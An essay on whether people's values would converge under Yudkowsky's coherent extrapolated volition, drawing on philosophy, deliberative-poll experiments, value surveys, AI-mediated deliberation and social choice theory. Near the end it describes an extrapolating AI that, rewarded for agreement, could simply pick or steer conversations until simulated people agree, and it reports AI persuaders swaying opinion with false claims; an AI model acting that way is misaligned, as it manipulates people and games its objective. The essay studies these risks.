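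Connie Rosati raised a related problem in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). People appreciate a life through their own character. A very timid man, for example, may be unable to learn what climbers love about mountains without becoming less timid. An ideal adviser who shared his character would then lack some information, and he could reasonably ask why the preferences of an adviser with a different character should count as his. Carlsmith gave a more extreme example, in which he imagined a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that compute something he can only describe as a bit like happiness. The present Joe cannot tell whether to trust galaxy Joe's warning that choosing a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake.

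Perhaps only one way of reflecting is right for a given person, but asking them may not reliably identify it. Yudkowsky took a similar approach when he wanted volitions "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". People are torn about how to reflect, as they are about other questions, and their answers might depend on trivial circumstances. Asking which way they would choose *after* reflection is circular, because the answer depends on how they reflect. It also rules out very little, since even someone whom a process had made care mainly about paperclips would approve of that process afterwards.

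Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson, in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), suggested that an AI could model several versions of a person with different experiences and have them settle matters in a kind of parliament, instead of putting all the information into one mind. This deals with Sobel's overloaded adviser, but the parliament needs voting rules, and different rules could produce different results. Carlsmith compared this to telling a group that cannot agree on a voting procedure to vote on it using the best procedure.

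The best reply to all this is that different ways of reflecting might lead to similar conclusions, and even where they don't, one person's possible selves would probably agree about a great deal. Carlsmith, for example, doubted that many of his possible selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible. Possible selves that end up with different values may also change in similar ways at first. If so, an AI could trust a moderate extrapolation more than a very long one.

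People might also correct for path dependence once they knew about it. The altruist could learn that she would have become an egoist if she had read the same books in reverse order, and become less confident in her conclusions. But people do not always treat such a discovery as a reason to change. Most people know that they would love a different town if they had grown up there, and they still love their own. Carlsmith regards the idea that reflection would avoid such accidents as another convenient guess about human psychology.

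If one person has several possible extrapolated volitions, it is unclear what it means for two people to agree. Suppose Ann and Ben would each answer yes to some moral question after 70% of the possible courses of reflection. If their reflections are independent, they will give the same answer 58% of the time. Two independent runs of Ann's own reflection would also agree 58% of the time, so the 42% disagreement between Ann and Ben is not due to any difference between them.

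If Ann answered yes 90% of the time and Ben only 10%, they would agree 18% of the time, while each would agree with a second run of themselves 82% of the time. So their disagreement would depend on who they are. The same test applies to groups. Men and women, for instance, can have separate volitions on a question only if the two sexes differ by more than one person would from one run to the next.

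If Ann and Ben reflected together, they might always end up agreeing with each other, even though a slightly different conversation would have led them both to the opposite answer. An AI could act on their agreement without hurting either of them, but the agreement would be poor evidence that their answer was the only one that well-informed people could reach.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to be cautious about results like these. He imagined that people's distant future selves had an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could understand. He thought the AI should not push cheesecake on people now, though it should probably stop them from destroying existing cheesecake. If the extrapolation became too chaotic, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down, rather than guess. These precautions limit the damage that path dependence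 could do, but they also mean a CEV would give less guidance.

### Do small differences grow?

Many researchers worry that an AI whose goals differ only slightly from human values would do terrible things. Its preferences might closely match ours among everyday options. But a superintelligence would search an immense range of possible worlds for the one that best meets its goals, and a world that extreme might be no better by our standards than one chosen at random. This is called "extremal Goodhart", after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical measure tends to stop working once policymakers use it as a target.

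In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks why two humans' values would not diverge in the same way. Humans share bodies, genes, brains and ways of growing up, but nobody has shown that these similarities are enough to prevent it. His example is classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. The two groups often think alike and read the same blogs, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would empty it. Classical utilitarians might also disagree among themselves about exactly which kind of bliss was best.

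He also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compared ordinary morality to a stretch of San Francisco Bay Area railway where several lines share a track. Any of these lines will take a passenger from Balboa Park to West Oakland, but after that the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line goes to Warm Springs, on the other side of the map. Utilitarians and religious believers agree that people should give to charity and not rob the poor, but their views diverge when taken to extremes. In Alexander's caricature, the utilitarian covers the universe with rats on heroin, while the believer sings hymns inside giant cubes of semi-precious stone.

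Better-informed people might still disagree partly because they have to extend their concepts to situations those concepts never had to cover. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who works on this problem, used temperature as an example in the interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022). The everyday idea of hot and cold has at least two legitimate successors: the physicist's definition in terms of energy and entropy, and a scientific account of how heat feels. But Newtonian concepts, in his view, had only one real successor after relativity. If "a good life" is like temperature, two people who use the phrase the same way today could extend it differently to minds that can copy themselves without either of them misusing it.

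How much harm disagreement does depends on how people's values fit together. Suppose that Ann and Ben care only about pleasure and knowledge. Ann gives pleasure a weight of 0.51 and knowledge 0.49, and Ben gives them the opposite weights. In ordinary life, people with more of one tend to have more of the other, so Ann and Ben rank most lives alike. But if an AI could turn 100 units of resources into either pleasure or knowledge, one for one, Ann would choose 100 units of pleasure and Ben 100 units of knowledge. Their small difference in values leads them to choose worlds with nothing in common, yet Ben's world scores 49 by Ann's standards, compared with 51 for her own.

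Things go much worse if somebody thinks each good is worthless without the other. Suppose Cara scores a world by multiplying its units of pleasure by its units of knowledge. Her best world has 50 of each and scores 2,500, while the world Ann would choose scores zero. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile in roughly this way. He suggested that if an AI preserved everything people value except their dislike of boredom, it might replay one perfect experience forever, and the future would be worth almost nothing. Carlsmith replies that some of his friends would be content with a universe like that. If they would still be content after reflection, Yudkowsky should regard them much as he regards an AI that wants paperclips.

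This reasoning leads to an absurd conclusion. Someone who thinks that any difference in values ruins the future cannot trust anybody else with it, or even themselves next week, since reading a book in the meantime could change their values. Carlsmith does not endorse that conclusion or attribute it to Yudkowsky, and he thinks many humans would create a far better world than a paperclip maximiser would. He uses it to show that one of the assumptions behind the worry must be rejected, at least between humans.

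The researcher Katja Grace offered one reason to think it does. A face without a nose no longer looks human, so faces are "fragile" in Yudkowsky's sense. But when a machine learns to draw faces from examples, it almost never leaves out the nose. Whether fragility matters depends on which differences are likely to occur. Humans may differ mostly in how much weight they give to things that nearly all of them value, as Ann and Ben do, and seldom leave one out altogether. But some people do, such as the experience-machine enthusiasts.

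A reader of Carlsmith's essay raised another objection. If sharing the world with people whose values differ from one's own were dangerous, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive, and a world of 800 million people would be better for each of them than one of 8 billion. That seems wrong. The objection holds where nobody has overwhelming power. Carlsmith similarly notes that people live together partly by never having to find out what their neighbours would do as dictators. So the argument from small differences is strongest when a single set of values determines everything, and much weaker when many people each decide a part.

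### Far from everyday life

Stuart Armstrong makes a similar argument about Yudkowsky's proposal in *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*. He imagines a fundamentalist Christian, a total utilitarian, a committed Marxist and an extreme libertarian. Knowing their ideologies barely helps us predict whether they are rude or kind to a waiter, but it helps more in predicting how they vote and which charities they support. If each could redesign the universe, ideology would be the most useful thing to know about them, and each would create a paradise that would be hell for the others.

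Armstrong concluded that the "coherent" and "extrapolated" parts of CEV are in tension. People's values look similar on nearby, practical matters, but becoming "more the people we wished we were" draws on their grand ideals, which differ the most. The further an AI extrapolates, the harder it becomes to find agreement. He suggested reversing the order, so that the AI first works out what humanity has in common and then extrapolates it.

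Combining people's values before extrapolating them would preserve much of their present agreement, but also their shared mistakes. If the ancient Greeks had done this, their combined values would have included glorious death in battle, and the few Greeks who might have thought better of it would have had little influence on what came next. It is also unclear who would do the reflecting, because a list of points on which billions of people agree cannot notice that two wishes conflict and feel uncomfortable about it, as a person can.

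One reply to Armstrong, apparently from Yudkowsky, questioned whether grand ideals would have so much influence. On this account, the AI would model how a fundamentalist would choose in specific situations they would actually live through, if they expected the same things to happen as the AI does. It would not model their outrage at being told that God doesn't exist. Most of the abstract thinking would play no part, and the fundamentalist would be choosing between everyday experiences, such as life in one neighbourhood or another. Armstrong himself thinks people are most alike in such choices.

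This is a good answer to the part of the problem that arises because people haven't pictured their utopias in detail. A libertarian who had to spend a month in the society he recommends might well ask for some changes. But people sometimes keep an ideal after seeing exactly what they must give up for it, as monks and revolutionaries do. Someone asked whether this had always been the plan, and a later commenter, apparently also Yudkowsky, conceded that he had not formulated the issue explicitly at the time and was still unsure how to balance people's verbal decisions against their urges. If the AI gives more weight to urges, people will agree more, though some would complain that it had ignored what they believe in.

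Other readers questioned how much agreement there is to begin with. One pointed out that social pressure can quickly and easily make people behave alike, while their values converge much more slowly, if at all. The Marxist and the libertarian may both be polite to a waiter because other people would disapprove if they weren't. Another reader was more hopeful, because people have learned to cooperate on a larger and larger scale, and wiser people might prefer a joint compromise to a fight. They could then agree about what to do without their ideals having moved any closer.

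### Doing without convergence

Joel Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, prefer not to rely on people coming to agree. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, they describe what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational people with enough time and information, and without bias or coercion, would all arrive at a single correct set of beliefs and values. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. Keeping Euclid's axiom gives the geometry of a flat surface, replacing it gives the geometry of a curved surface, and both systems are consistent.

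The comparison with geometry works only up to a point. Mathematicians are free to study either geometry, but whether people would agree after reflection is an empirical question, like whether the ground a surveyor measures is flat. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge this when they call for empirical study of the question. They also list CEV among the views that rest on the axiom, although Yudkowsky allowed that extrapolated volitions might never cohere.

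Their evidence is that some disagreements persist among people with plenty of education, information and time to think. This is a reason to doubt that people would easily agree if they knew more and thought longer. It is weaker evidence against the claim that they would agree after *ideal* reflection, since educated people are often skilled at defending what they already believe, and an extrapolation should remove that fault. But if every lasting disagreement were blamed on such faults, the claim that people would converge would become trivial, as it would for Parfit's ideal judges.

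The quilt paper argues that the problem also applies to factual questions. Different communities settle disputes by experiment, by scripture, by asking their elders or by talking until everyone agrees. Leibo and colleagues regard all of these methods as norms that people absorb from those around them. They cite research suggesting that people depend on traditional techniques without understanding why they work. For example, a cook may follow a recipe that removes the poison from a root without knowing which steps matter. Most people may follow moral rules with a similar lack of understanding.

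*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) develops the same idea. It counts a thought as rational for a given person if it is a likely continuation of what that person has observed, given the standards of reasoning they have learned from their community. If rationality is only this, "what people would want if they reasoned better" has no single meaning. For example, paying closer attention to scripture would be part of reasoning better for a believer but not for a scientist.

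But according to the same paper, some standards of reasoning spread because they lead to successful predictions, particularly where people check their beliefs against the physical world. If a community's engineers consult only their elders and their bridges fall down, the community has a reason to change how it reasons about bridges. This puts some pressure on people everywhere to agree about facts, but values aren't corrected in this way. Yudkowsky himself wrote, in a passage that Carlsmith quotes, that reality "hits back" at wrong predictions but not at a choice of goals. He was explaining why an AI might reflect carefully and still end up with alien values, but the point seems to apply to people too.

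Arbital offers a more hopeful comparison with science. Suppose two physicists disagree about the mass of the electron, with one believing it is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and the other believing it is a million times smaller. Neither would split the difference or let the other program an AI with what each considers the wrong number, but both could accept an AI that works out the answer from the evidence. People who disagree about values might similarly accept a common method of extrapolation. But the electron has a mass whatever the physicists believe. If each person's values are instead whatever that person would arrive at, a shared method can give people different answers that are both right.

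Leibo and colleagues would look for ways to live with disagreement instead of seeking agreement. They observe that members of a parliament pass laws without sharing values, because they follow the same rules of procedure, and that people accept a judge's ruling against them if they think the court is legitimate. They argue that AI systems should likewise follow the norms of the setting they work in, and should keep learning from people's approval and disapproval. They also argue that communities should be able to adjust the systems they use, and that many overlapping authorities should share control of these systems.

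This invites the charge of relativism, since some communities have cruel norms. The quilt paper replies that norms can vary between communities while the standards for good peacekeeping institutions stay the same, so people can study rigorously which institutions keep the peace. That answers the charge that the approach has no standards, but it is less reassuring to a person whom a peaceful community treats badly. The reply also assumes that peace between communities is worth having, which is itself a value, though far more people share it than share a religion. A coherent Caligula would not share it, and he would obey the rules only while others could punish him.

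Leibo and colleagues also disagree with Yudkowsky less than the talk of rival axioms suggests. They still distinguish disputes that better information and discussion could settle from those that come from incompatible ways of seeing the world. A cautious believer in convergence makes the same distinction, but expects that information and discussion could settle more disputes.

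## Do people's values come together when they learn and deliberate?

Researchers can partly test how many disputes better information and discussion would settle. They have given ordinary people a weekend with experts, surveyed professional ethicists, and followed opinion in dozens of countries for forty years. Each kind of study resembles only one part of the extrapolation Yudkowsky described, and none can give people complete knowledge or a thousand years to think.

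### A weekend with the other side

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly. The organisers survey a random sample of the public and then bring those people together, usually for a weekend. Participants read briefing materials that experts from opposing sides have checked, discuss them in small groups with a moderator, and question panels of experts who disagree. At the end they answer the survey questions again in confidence, and nobody asks them to reach a consensus.

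*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment called America in One Room, in which 526 registered voters met in Dallas in September 2019 to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. These voters and a control group of 844 who did not attend rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). On 26 of the proposals, Democrats and Republicans mostly took opposite sides, and at least 15% of each party chose the most extreme answer.

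After the weekend, the two parties' average ratings were closer on 22 of those 26 proposals. The share of Republicans who wanted to admit fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. Support among Democrats for a government-funded savings bond for every newborn fell from 62% to 21%. The control group hardly changed. Each party's average warmth towards the other, on a scale from 0 to 100, also rose from about 20 to between 32 and 35.

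These are large changes for one weekend, but most of the disagreement remained. Averaged over all 26 proposals, the gap between the parties fell from 3.9 points to 3.0. It grew slightly on the Green New Deal, a plan for heavy public investment in renewable energy and infrastructure. The parties also moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that had not been so polarised. Fishkin and colleagues had expected deliberation to work best on the polarised questions, because partisans had often formed their views on those after hearing only one side. If they were right, the weekend worked by correcting one-sided information, which is one of the removable causes of disagreement Yudkowsky named. The results don't show how much people would still disagree once they had heard everything.

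In earlier polls that tested the parts of the process separately, people who only received information hardly changed their minds. So an AI that gave each person the facts separately might find less agreement than one that also had people "grow up farther together", as in the 2004 definition. It is less clear whether the extra agreement would come from better reasoning or from people getting to like each other.

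Most of the questions were also about policies, and people can change their minds about a policy without changing their values. Democrats who turned against the savings bonds worried about the national debt, but presumably cared about poor children as much as before. Some changes faded over the following year, but differences in how people intended to vote persisted. Teaching material from PolicyEd (2022) assumes that participants went back to their old views. Stanford FSI's *New National Deliberative Poll Shows Bipartisan Support for Polarizing Issues* reports that a later poll in the series, on how American elections and courts should work, again moved Republicans and Democrats towards agreement. Fishkin and his collaborators ran that poll too, so it isn't an independent check.

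### Agreeing about what the question is

Deliberation can also help people make a collective decision without bringing their wishes closer together. The 18th-century mathematician Condorcet noticed that majority voting can produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, even when each voter's preferences are consistent. Suppose Dana, Eli and Faye must choose one kind of power station for their town.

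| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Coal | Gas | Wind |
| Eli | Gas | Wind | Coal |
| Faye | Wind | Coal | Gas |

Dana and Faye prefer coal to gas, so coal beats gas by two votes to one. Dana and Eli prefer gas to wind, so gas beats wind. Eli and Faye prefer wind to coal, so wind beats coal. Whatever the town builds, a majority would rather have something else. This is called a Condorcet cycle. If the town votes between two options and then puts the winner against the third, whoever decides the order of the votes can choose the result. Kenneth Arrow later proved that related problems affect far more than majority voting.

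Now suppose the three talk and realise that they are weighing cost against cleanliness. Coal is cheap and dirty, wind is clean and expensive, and gas is in between. Faye cares most about clean air, so she still ranks wind first but now ranks gas above coal. Gas then beats coal with the votes of Eli and Faye, and beats wind with the votes of Dana and Eli. This removes the cycle, and gas wins, although all three voters still have different first choices.

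Their preferences have become "single-peaked", meaning that the options can be put in one order (coal, gas, wind) so that each person has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it in either direction. Faye's original ranking did not fit because she preferred both coal and wind to gas. The economist Duncan Black showed that when everyone's preferences are single-peaked along the same order, majority voting cannot cycle and the middle voter's favourite wins.

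List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested whether deliberation has this effect on real people. They used nine deliberative polls covering thirteen issues, including electricity supply in Texas, the British monarchy and an airport in New Haven. For each issue, they found the order of the options that fitted the most people and recorded the share it fitted. Deliberation raised this share by about 10 percentage points on average. In a poll on whether towns around New Haven should share their tax revenue, it rose from 52% to 80%. But on the three issues the public had already discussed most, it did not rise on average.

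They also measured ordinary agreement as the chance that two people picked at random share a first choice. Agreement rose on only four of the thirteen issues and fell slightly on average. In one Texas poll, 112 of the 156 people with a clear first choice initially favoured energy conservation over building any new power stations. After deliberating, only 79 of 225 did, and almost as many preferred new coal plants. People seem to have started with an easy answer to a question they had hardly considered, then diverged as they learned about the alternatives.

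The same process that brought Republicans and Democrats closer in Dallas left Texans further apart about electricity. This may be because deliberation seems to move people away from positions they have not thought about, which reduces disagreement if they started at opposite extremes and increases it if they started with the same slogan. For CEV, more thought could therefore make a majority's wishes easier to identify without making nearly everyone share them. The town's choice of gas would not be coherent in Yudkowsky's sense, because two of the three voters wanted something else. In some conflicts, the options also don't fit on one line. A dispute about whether to create new kinds of conscious beings might involve their welfare, the rights of people already alive and the will of God, and people might never come to arrange the options in the same way.

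### Who is in the room

Psychologists have known since the 1960s that discussion can drive people apart. In 1970, David Myers and George Bishop grouped American high-school students with others who had similar racial attitudes. After discussion, the more prejudiced groups became more prejudiced and the less prejudiced groups became less so. This is called group polarisation, in which members of a like-minded group tend to end up with a more extreme version of the view they already leaned towards.

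In a 2005 experiment in Colorado, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie gathered 63 people from Boulder, a left-leaning city, and Colorado Springs, a conservative one. Participants talked in small groups with others from their own city about climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. People from Boulder moved left and people from Colorado Springs moved right, even in their private answers. Members of each group also came to agree more with one another.

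That is roughly how a sub-volition would look, but the experimenters had created the blocs, or at least sharpened them, by deciding who talked to whom. If they had mixed the two cities, the result might have resembled Dallas. The phrase "grown up farther together" doesn't specify who grows up with whom. An AI that simulated men and women reflecting separately, or each religion reflecting among its own members, might therefore report several coherent volitions that existed only because of how it had arranged the conversations.

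Fishkin and colleagues take two explanations of group polarisation from Sunstein's work. The first is that like-minded people share a one-sided supply of arguments. If six people each know three arguments for a policy and one against it, with no overlap, then after pooling them each person has heard fifteen new arguments for the policy and five against. All six could become more confident without anyone making a mistake in reasoning or saying anything false. The second explanation is social comparison, in which people notice their friends' positions and adjust their own to keep their standing in the group.

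Complete knowledge would remove the first cause, because everyone would have heard every argument, but it might not remove the second. A person who knew everything might still care what their friends thought of them, unless they would rather not be influenced that way. An AI extrapolating volitions would then need to tell this pressure apart from the good influence people have on each other's characters, which Yudkowsky wanted to keep.

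Deliberative polls are designed to weaken both causes. Organisers assign people to small groups at random, so the groups are mixed, and moderators make sure each group discusses arguments on both sides. People give their final answers in confidence, so they have less reason to go along with the group.

Deliberation may bring people's views closer even without mixing people who disagree. In an experiment in Finland, Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä had people who shared a view on immigration discuss it with a trained facilitator, background information and rules for fair discussion. Opponents of immigration became more tolerant even when they talked only to other opponents. This suggests the rules and information can matter as much as who is in the group, though it is one experiment on one subject.

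### Philosophers after years of argument

Professional philosophers reflect for decades rather than a weekend, and they know most of the standard arguments against their own positions. The 2020 PhilPapers Survey, by David Bourget and David Chalmers, polled 1,785 of them.

They found philosophers split on the most general questions in ethics. About 32% accepted or leaned towards deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules as well as results. About 31% chose consequentialism, which judges acts by results alone, and 37% chose virtue ethics, which starts from good character. Respondents could pick more than one. Parfit may have been right that rival traditions are converging on the same view, but if so, few philosophers have reached it yet.

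They agreed much more about particular cases. Roughly 75% thought capital punishment impermissible and 18% thought it permissible. About 82% thought first-trimester abortion permissible in ordinary circumstances. If offered a machine that would give them a lifetime of perfect simulated experiences, 77% would refuse to enter it and 13% would accept. They were more divided about eating meat. About 45% thought people should be vegetarian or vegan, while 48% saw nothing wrong with eating meat in ordinary circumstances.

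This pattern fits Armstrong's point that people are more alike in their practical judgements than in their grand ideals. Agreement about cases might be enough for a CEV that only sets a few background rules.

But the survey can't show that reflection produced the agreement. Gallup found in the same year that 55% of Americans supported the death penalty for murder, so philosophers are clearly unusual, even allowing for the many who are not American. They may have been unusual before they read any philosophy, but nobody has a matching survey of them at eighteen. People who choose an academic career tend to be on the political left, and that may explain their opinions about executions more than reflection does.

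The persistent disagreement is equally hard to interpret. Philosophers make their names by defending positions that others reject, an incentive that an extrapolation would not include. They are also not ideal reasoners. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman showed in 2012 that the order in which philosophers read moral puzzles affected their judgements about them and which general principles they later endorsed. In a later study, asking philosophers to take time to reflect did not remove the effect. Philosophers, like the imaginary altruist with her novel, can therefore reach different conclusions by reading the same material in a different order.

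I think decades of study do not bring people to a single moral theory, and when people agree about particular cases, study may not be the reason.

### Forty years of world opinion

Recent history provides a rough test, on a larger scale, of whether values converge as people learn more. Since the early 1980s most countries have become richer, and films, television and the internet have made it much easier for people to learn how others live. Many social scientists expected values to grow more alike as a result.

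Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, checked this with the World Values Survey, which has interviewed representative samples of people in many countries since 1981. They used answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries to 40 questions about values, such as whether divorce is justifiable and whether children should learn obedience. They put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1, then measured how widely the country averages were spread for each question. If the spread grows over time, countries are diverging on that question.

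The spread of opinion between countries grew for 27 of the 40 questions. It rose by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 61% on euthanasia. Countries diverged most on questions that set personal freedom against obedience to the group, mostly because rich Western countries moved away from everyone else. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% when interviewers first asked to 18% in the most recent surveys, while the share of Pakistanis rose from 32% to 49%.

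Thirteen questions were exceptions to the trend and showed no divergence between countries. Neighbouring countries became more alike, so that by the end of the period a country's location predicted its values much better than at the start. The divergence between countries also slowed over time. Disagreement within countries showed no general trend, rising in some and falling in others. The countries whose citizens agreed most with each other tended to differ most from the rest of the world. This is relevant to the question of sub-volitions, though these are averages of present opinion and not the settled wishes of Swedes or Ghanaians.

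Some of the divergence may come from countries moving toward the same values at different speeds. In 2000 the average rating for whether homosexuality is justifiable was 0.49 in Canada and 0.29 in Hong Kong. Twenty years later it was 0.74 in Canada and 0.44 in Hong Kong. Both places had become more accepting, but the gap between them had grown by half. If Canada has nearly finished changing and Hong Kong has not, the gap will eventually close. The recent slowdown fits this explanation, but it would also fit if countries had settled into permanently different positions. Different speeds also can't explain Pakistan and Australia, which moved in opposite directions on obedience.

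Jackson and Medvedev conclude that globalisation and contact between groups are not enough to make values converge. That counts against the hope that people's values would converge if they only knew more about each other. It is weaker evidence about extrapolated volitions, because the people in these surveys did not become measurably wiser. Governments and churches were trying to influence them the whole time, and some countries may have stressed their traditions to distinguish themselves from the West. A person who learned that this was why they valued obedience might or might not keep valuing it.

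### Machines that look for common ground

Newer experiments use an AI as the moderator. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published results from a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. One language model drafted several statements that the whole group might accept, and a second predicted how much each member would like each draft. The system used these predictions to simulate a vote among the drafts. The members then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it.

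More than 5,000 people in Britain took part. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that they preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time. Group members' views also moved towards a common position. The successful statements incorporated dissenters' views as well as the majority's. The models tested are now several generations old, so the 56% figure is weak evidence of how well an AI could do the job today.

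A more basic limit on its relevance to CEV is that people can endorse the same sentence for different reasons, and a skilled writer can find words vague enough for everyone to accept. "The government should support families" might please a socialist and a conservative who would disagree about which laws should follow. People's own positions also moved, which is stronger evidence, but they moved after a system had searched for the wording they were most likely to accept.

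The same review describes a 2025 objection by Volpe, who argues that a machine built to maximise consensus may get deliberation wrong, and that Habermas himself did not think people should make consensus the goal of a discussion. Yudkowsky likewise refused to force volitions to cohere.

Later work has moved away from the single agreed statement. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests that common ground can include a shared account of what a group agrees and disagrees about. List and his colleagues found something similar in the polls, where people came to agree about what was in dispute. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) argues that the voting rule in an AI mediation system should guarantee minorities some influence in every possible discussion, so that they can at least avoid the statements they dislike most. Without that guarantee, a statement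 might be presented as a group's view while leaving out the views of some members.

People also have limited time to read and reply, however fast the AI works. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore explores having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. Of all these designs, it is the closest to Yudkowsky's, because a machine has to work out what a person would say in a conversation they never have. However, agreement between representatives is harder to interpret. If they all run on similar language models, two of them may agree because they had the same training, even though the people they represent would have continued to disagree.

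### Good reasons or good salesmanship

All these studies record that people changed their minds, but they are much weaker evidence about why, which is what matters for an extrapolation. A group's agreement is evidence about its members' volition if they agreed because they learned something true, but it mostly reflects the speaker's influence if a clever speaker talked them into it.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared current AI systems with human persuaders, including world champion debaters, in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the experiments on political opinions, people rated a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, and rated it again. Elite debaters moved opinions about 8 points further than a neutral chat did, and AI moved them about 14 points further. Of the people who began by opposing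 the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it said. It wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across the different kinds of persuader, the number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims. People's sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to how many of the partner's claims were false, and false claims contributed as much as true ones to their feeling that they had learned a lot.

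So a person's feeling of having been convinced by good reasons is poor evidence that they were. There are better tests, though none is conclusive. One is to ask whether an equally able advocate for the opposite view would have moved the person just as far the other way. If so, the result depended on who happened to be speaking. Deliberative polls try to guard against this by presenting both sides, but giving the sides equal time does not make their experts equally good speakers.

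Another test is whether the change depends on learning true things. List and colleagues found some evidence that it does when they divided participants by how many factual questions they could answer at the end of the weekend. The share whose preferences fitted a common order rose by about 15 percentage points among those who knew more, and by 5 among those who knew less. People who do well on such quizzes may differ in other ways, but the gap is hard to explain if participants were only copying each other.

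Lasting change is a less reliable sign of learning, because propaganda can keep its effect for a lifetime if people hear it every day, and someone can forget an excellent argument within a week. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. Some effects of America in One Room also faded, which could mean that the weekend was mere salesmanship or that participants went home to the same one-sided news as before.

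People could also learn exactly how they came to change their minds and say whether they still stand by the change. An environmentalist who finds out that half the statistics in the conversation that changed her mind were invented would probably want to reconsider. This test is the closest to Yudkowsky's idea that people should have a say in how their volitions are extrapolated. It isn't conclusive, because a thorough enough persuader could also change what people think of persuasion.

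Unlike these researchers, an AI that could model people well enough to extrapolate their volitions could simulate the same person considering the same question many times, vary the speakers, the other participants and the order of the arguments, and keep only the conclusions that came out the same each time. It would also be far better at persuasion than any system in these experiments. If its designers rewarded it for finding agreement, the easiest strategy would be to choose whichever conversations made the simulated people agree.

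## Can volitions that differ still be satisfied together?

An AI would have less reason to push people towards agreement if those who disagree could each get most of what they want. Whether this is possible depends partly on what their preferences are about.

### Four kinds of conflict

Suppose Nora and Gus are neighbours beside a lake. Nora likes to swim at dawn and Gus likes to sleep until noon. These preferences concern their own lives and cause no trouble. They both want the only sandy part of the shore, so they conflict over a common resource. Each also wants the biggest house on the lake, which makes them rivals for rank. Nora, who is religious, wants Gus to go to church, which is a preference about how another person lives. After years of quarrelling, Gus would also enjoy seeing Nora miserable, even if he gained nothing else from it.

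If a superintelligence made them both enormously rich, it could settle the dispute over the beach by bringing in more sand or digging a second lake. That works only if they don't care which beach they get. Someone who wants the original *Mona Lisa* won't be content with a perfect copy, and two religions that claim the same holy site can't each have it to themselves. But most of what people compete for today, such as food, housing and medical care, isn't unique in this way.

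Only one of the neighbours can have the biggest house, however rich they both become. Economists call such goods positional, because their value to the owner depends on what other people have. Forethought gives the example of someone who wants more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival. People can avoid this conflict if they care about different contests, for example if Gus takes pride in his house and Nora in her swimming. But an AI could not satisfy two people who both care only about having the bigger house.

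Wealth would not get Gus to church either, and it would give him more ways to spend his Sundays. An AI could satisfy his wish to see Nora miserable by showing him convincing films of her weeping, but only if he didn't know she was happy, and extrapolation assumes that people know the facts. If he still wanted her to suffer when he knew everything, no amount of resources could satisfy them both.

### Lady Chatterley's Lover

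Preferences about other people's lives cause problems even in a society that believes in personal freedom. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen proved that no rule for turning individual preferences into a collective choice can meet two modest demands for every possible set of preferences. The first is that if everybody prefers one outcome to another, the rule should rank the preferred outcome higher. The second is that at least two people should each have the final say over some choice that is their own business.

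His example concerns two men, Prude and Lewd, and a copy of D. H. Lawrence's novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, which was the subject of an obscenity trial in London in 1960. Prude most wants nobody to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd most wants Prude to have to read it. His second choice is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it, which he thinks would be a waste.

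Whether Lewd reads the book or nobody does is Lewd's business, and he wants to read it. Whether Prude reads it or nobody does is Prude's business, and he doesn't want to. So a society that respects both men's freedom ranks "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it", and "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it". It should therefore rank Lewd reading the book above Prude reading it. But both men would rather Prude read it. Respecting that shared preference too would complete a cycle like the one in the vote about power stations, although this one involves only two people and no vote.

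Allan Gibbard, who imagined the coherent Caligula, also came up with a nastier case. Alice loves blue houses and hates red ones, while Bob loves green and hates yellow. They loathe each other so much that each would live in a house they hate to make the other do the same. Left alone, Alice would paint her house blue and Bob would paint his green, but both would prefer a world in which hers is red and his is yellow. An AI that satisfied this shared preference would leave each of them in a house they hate.

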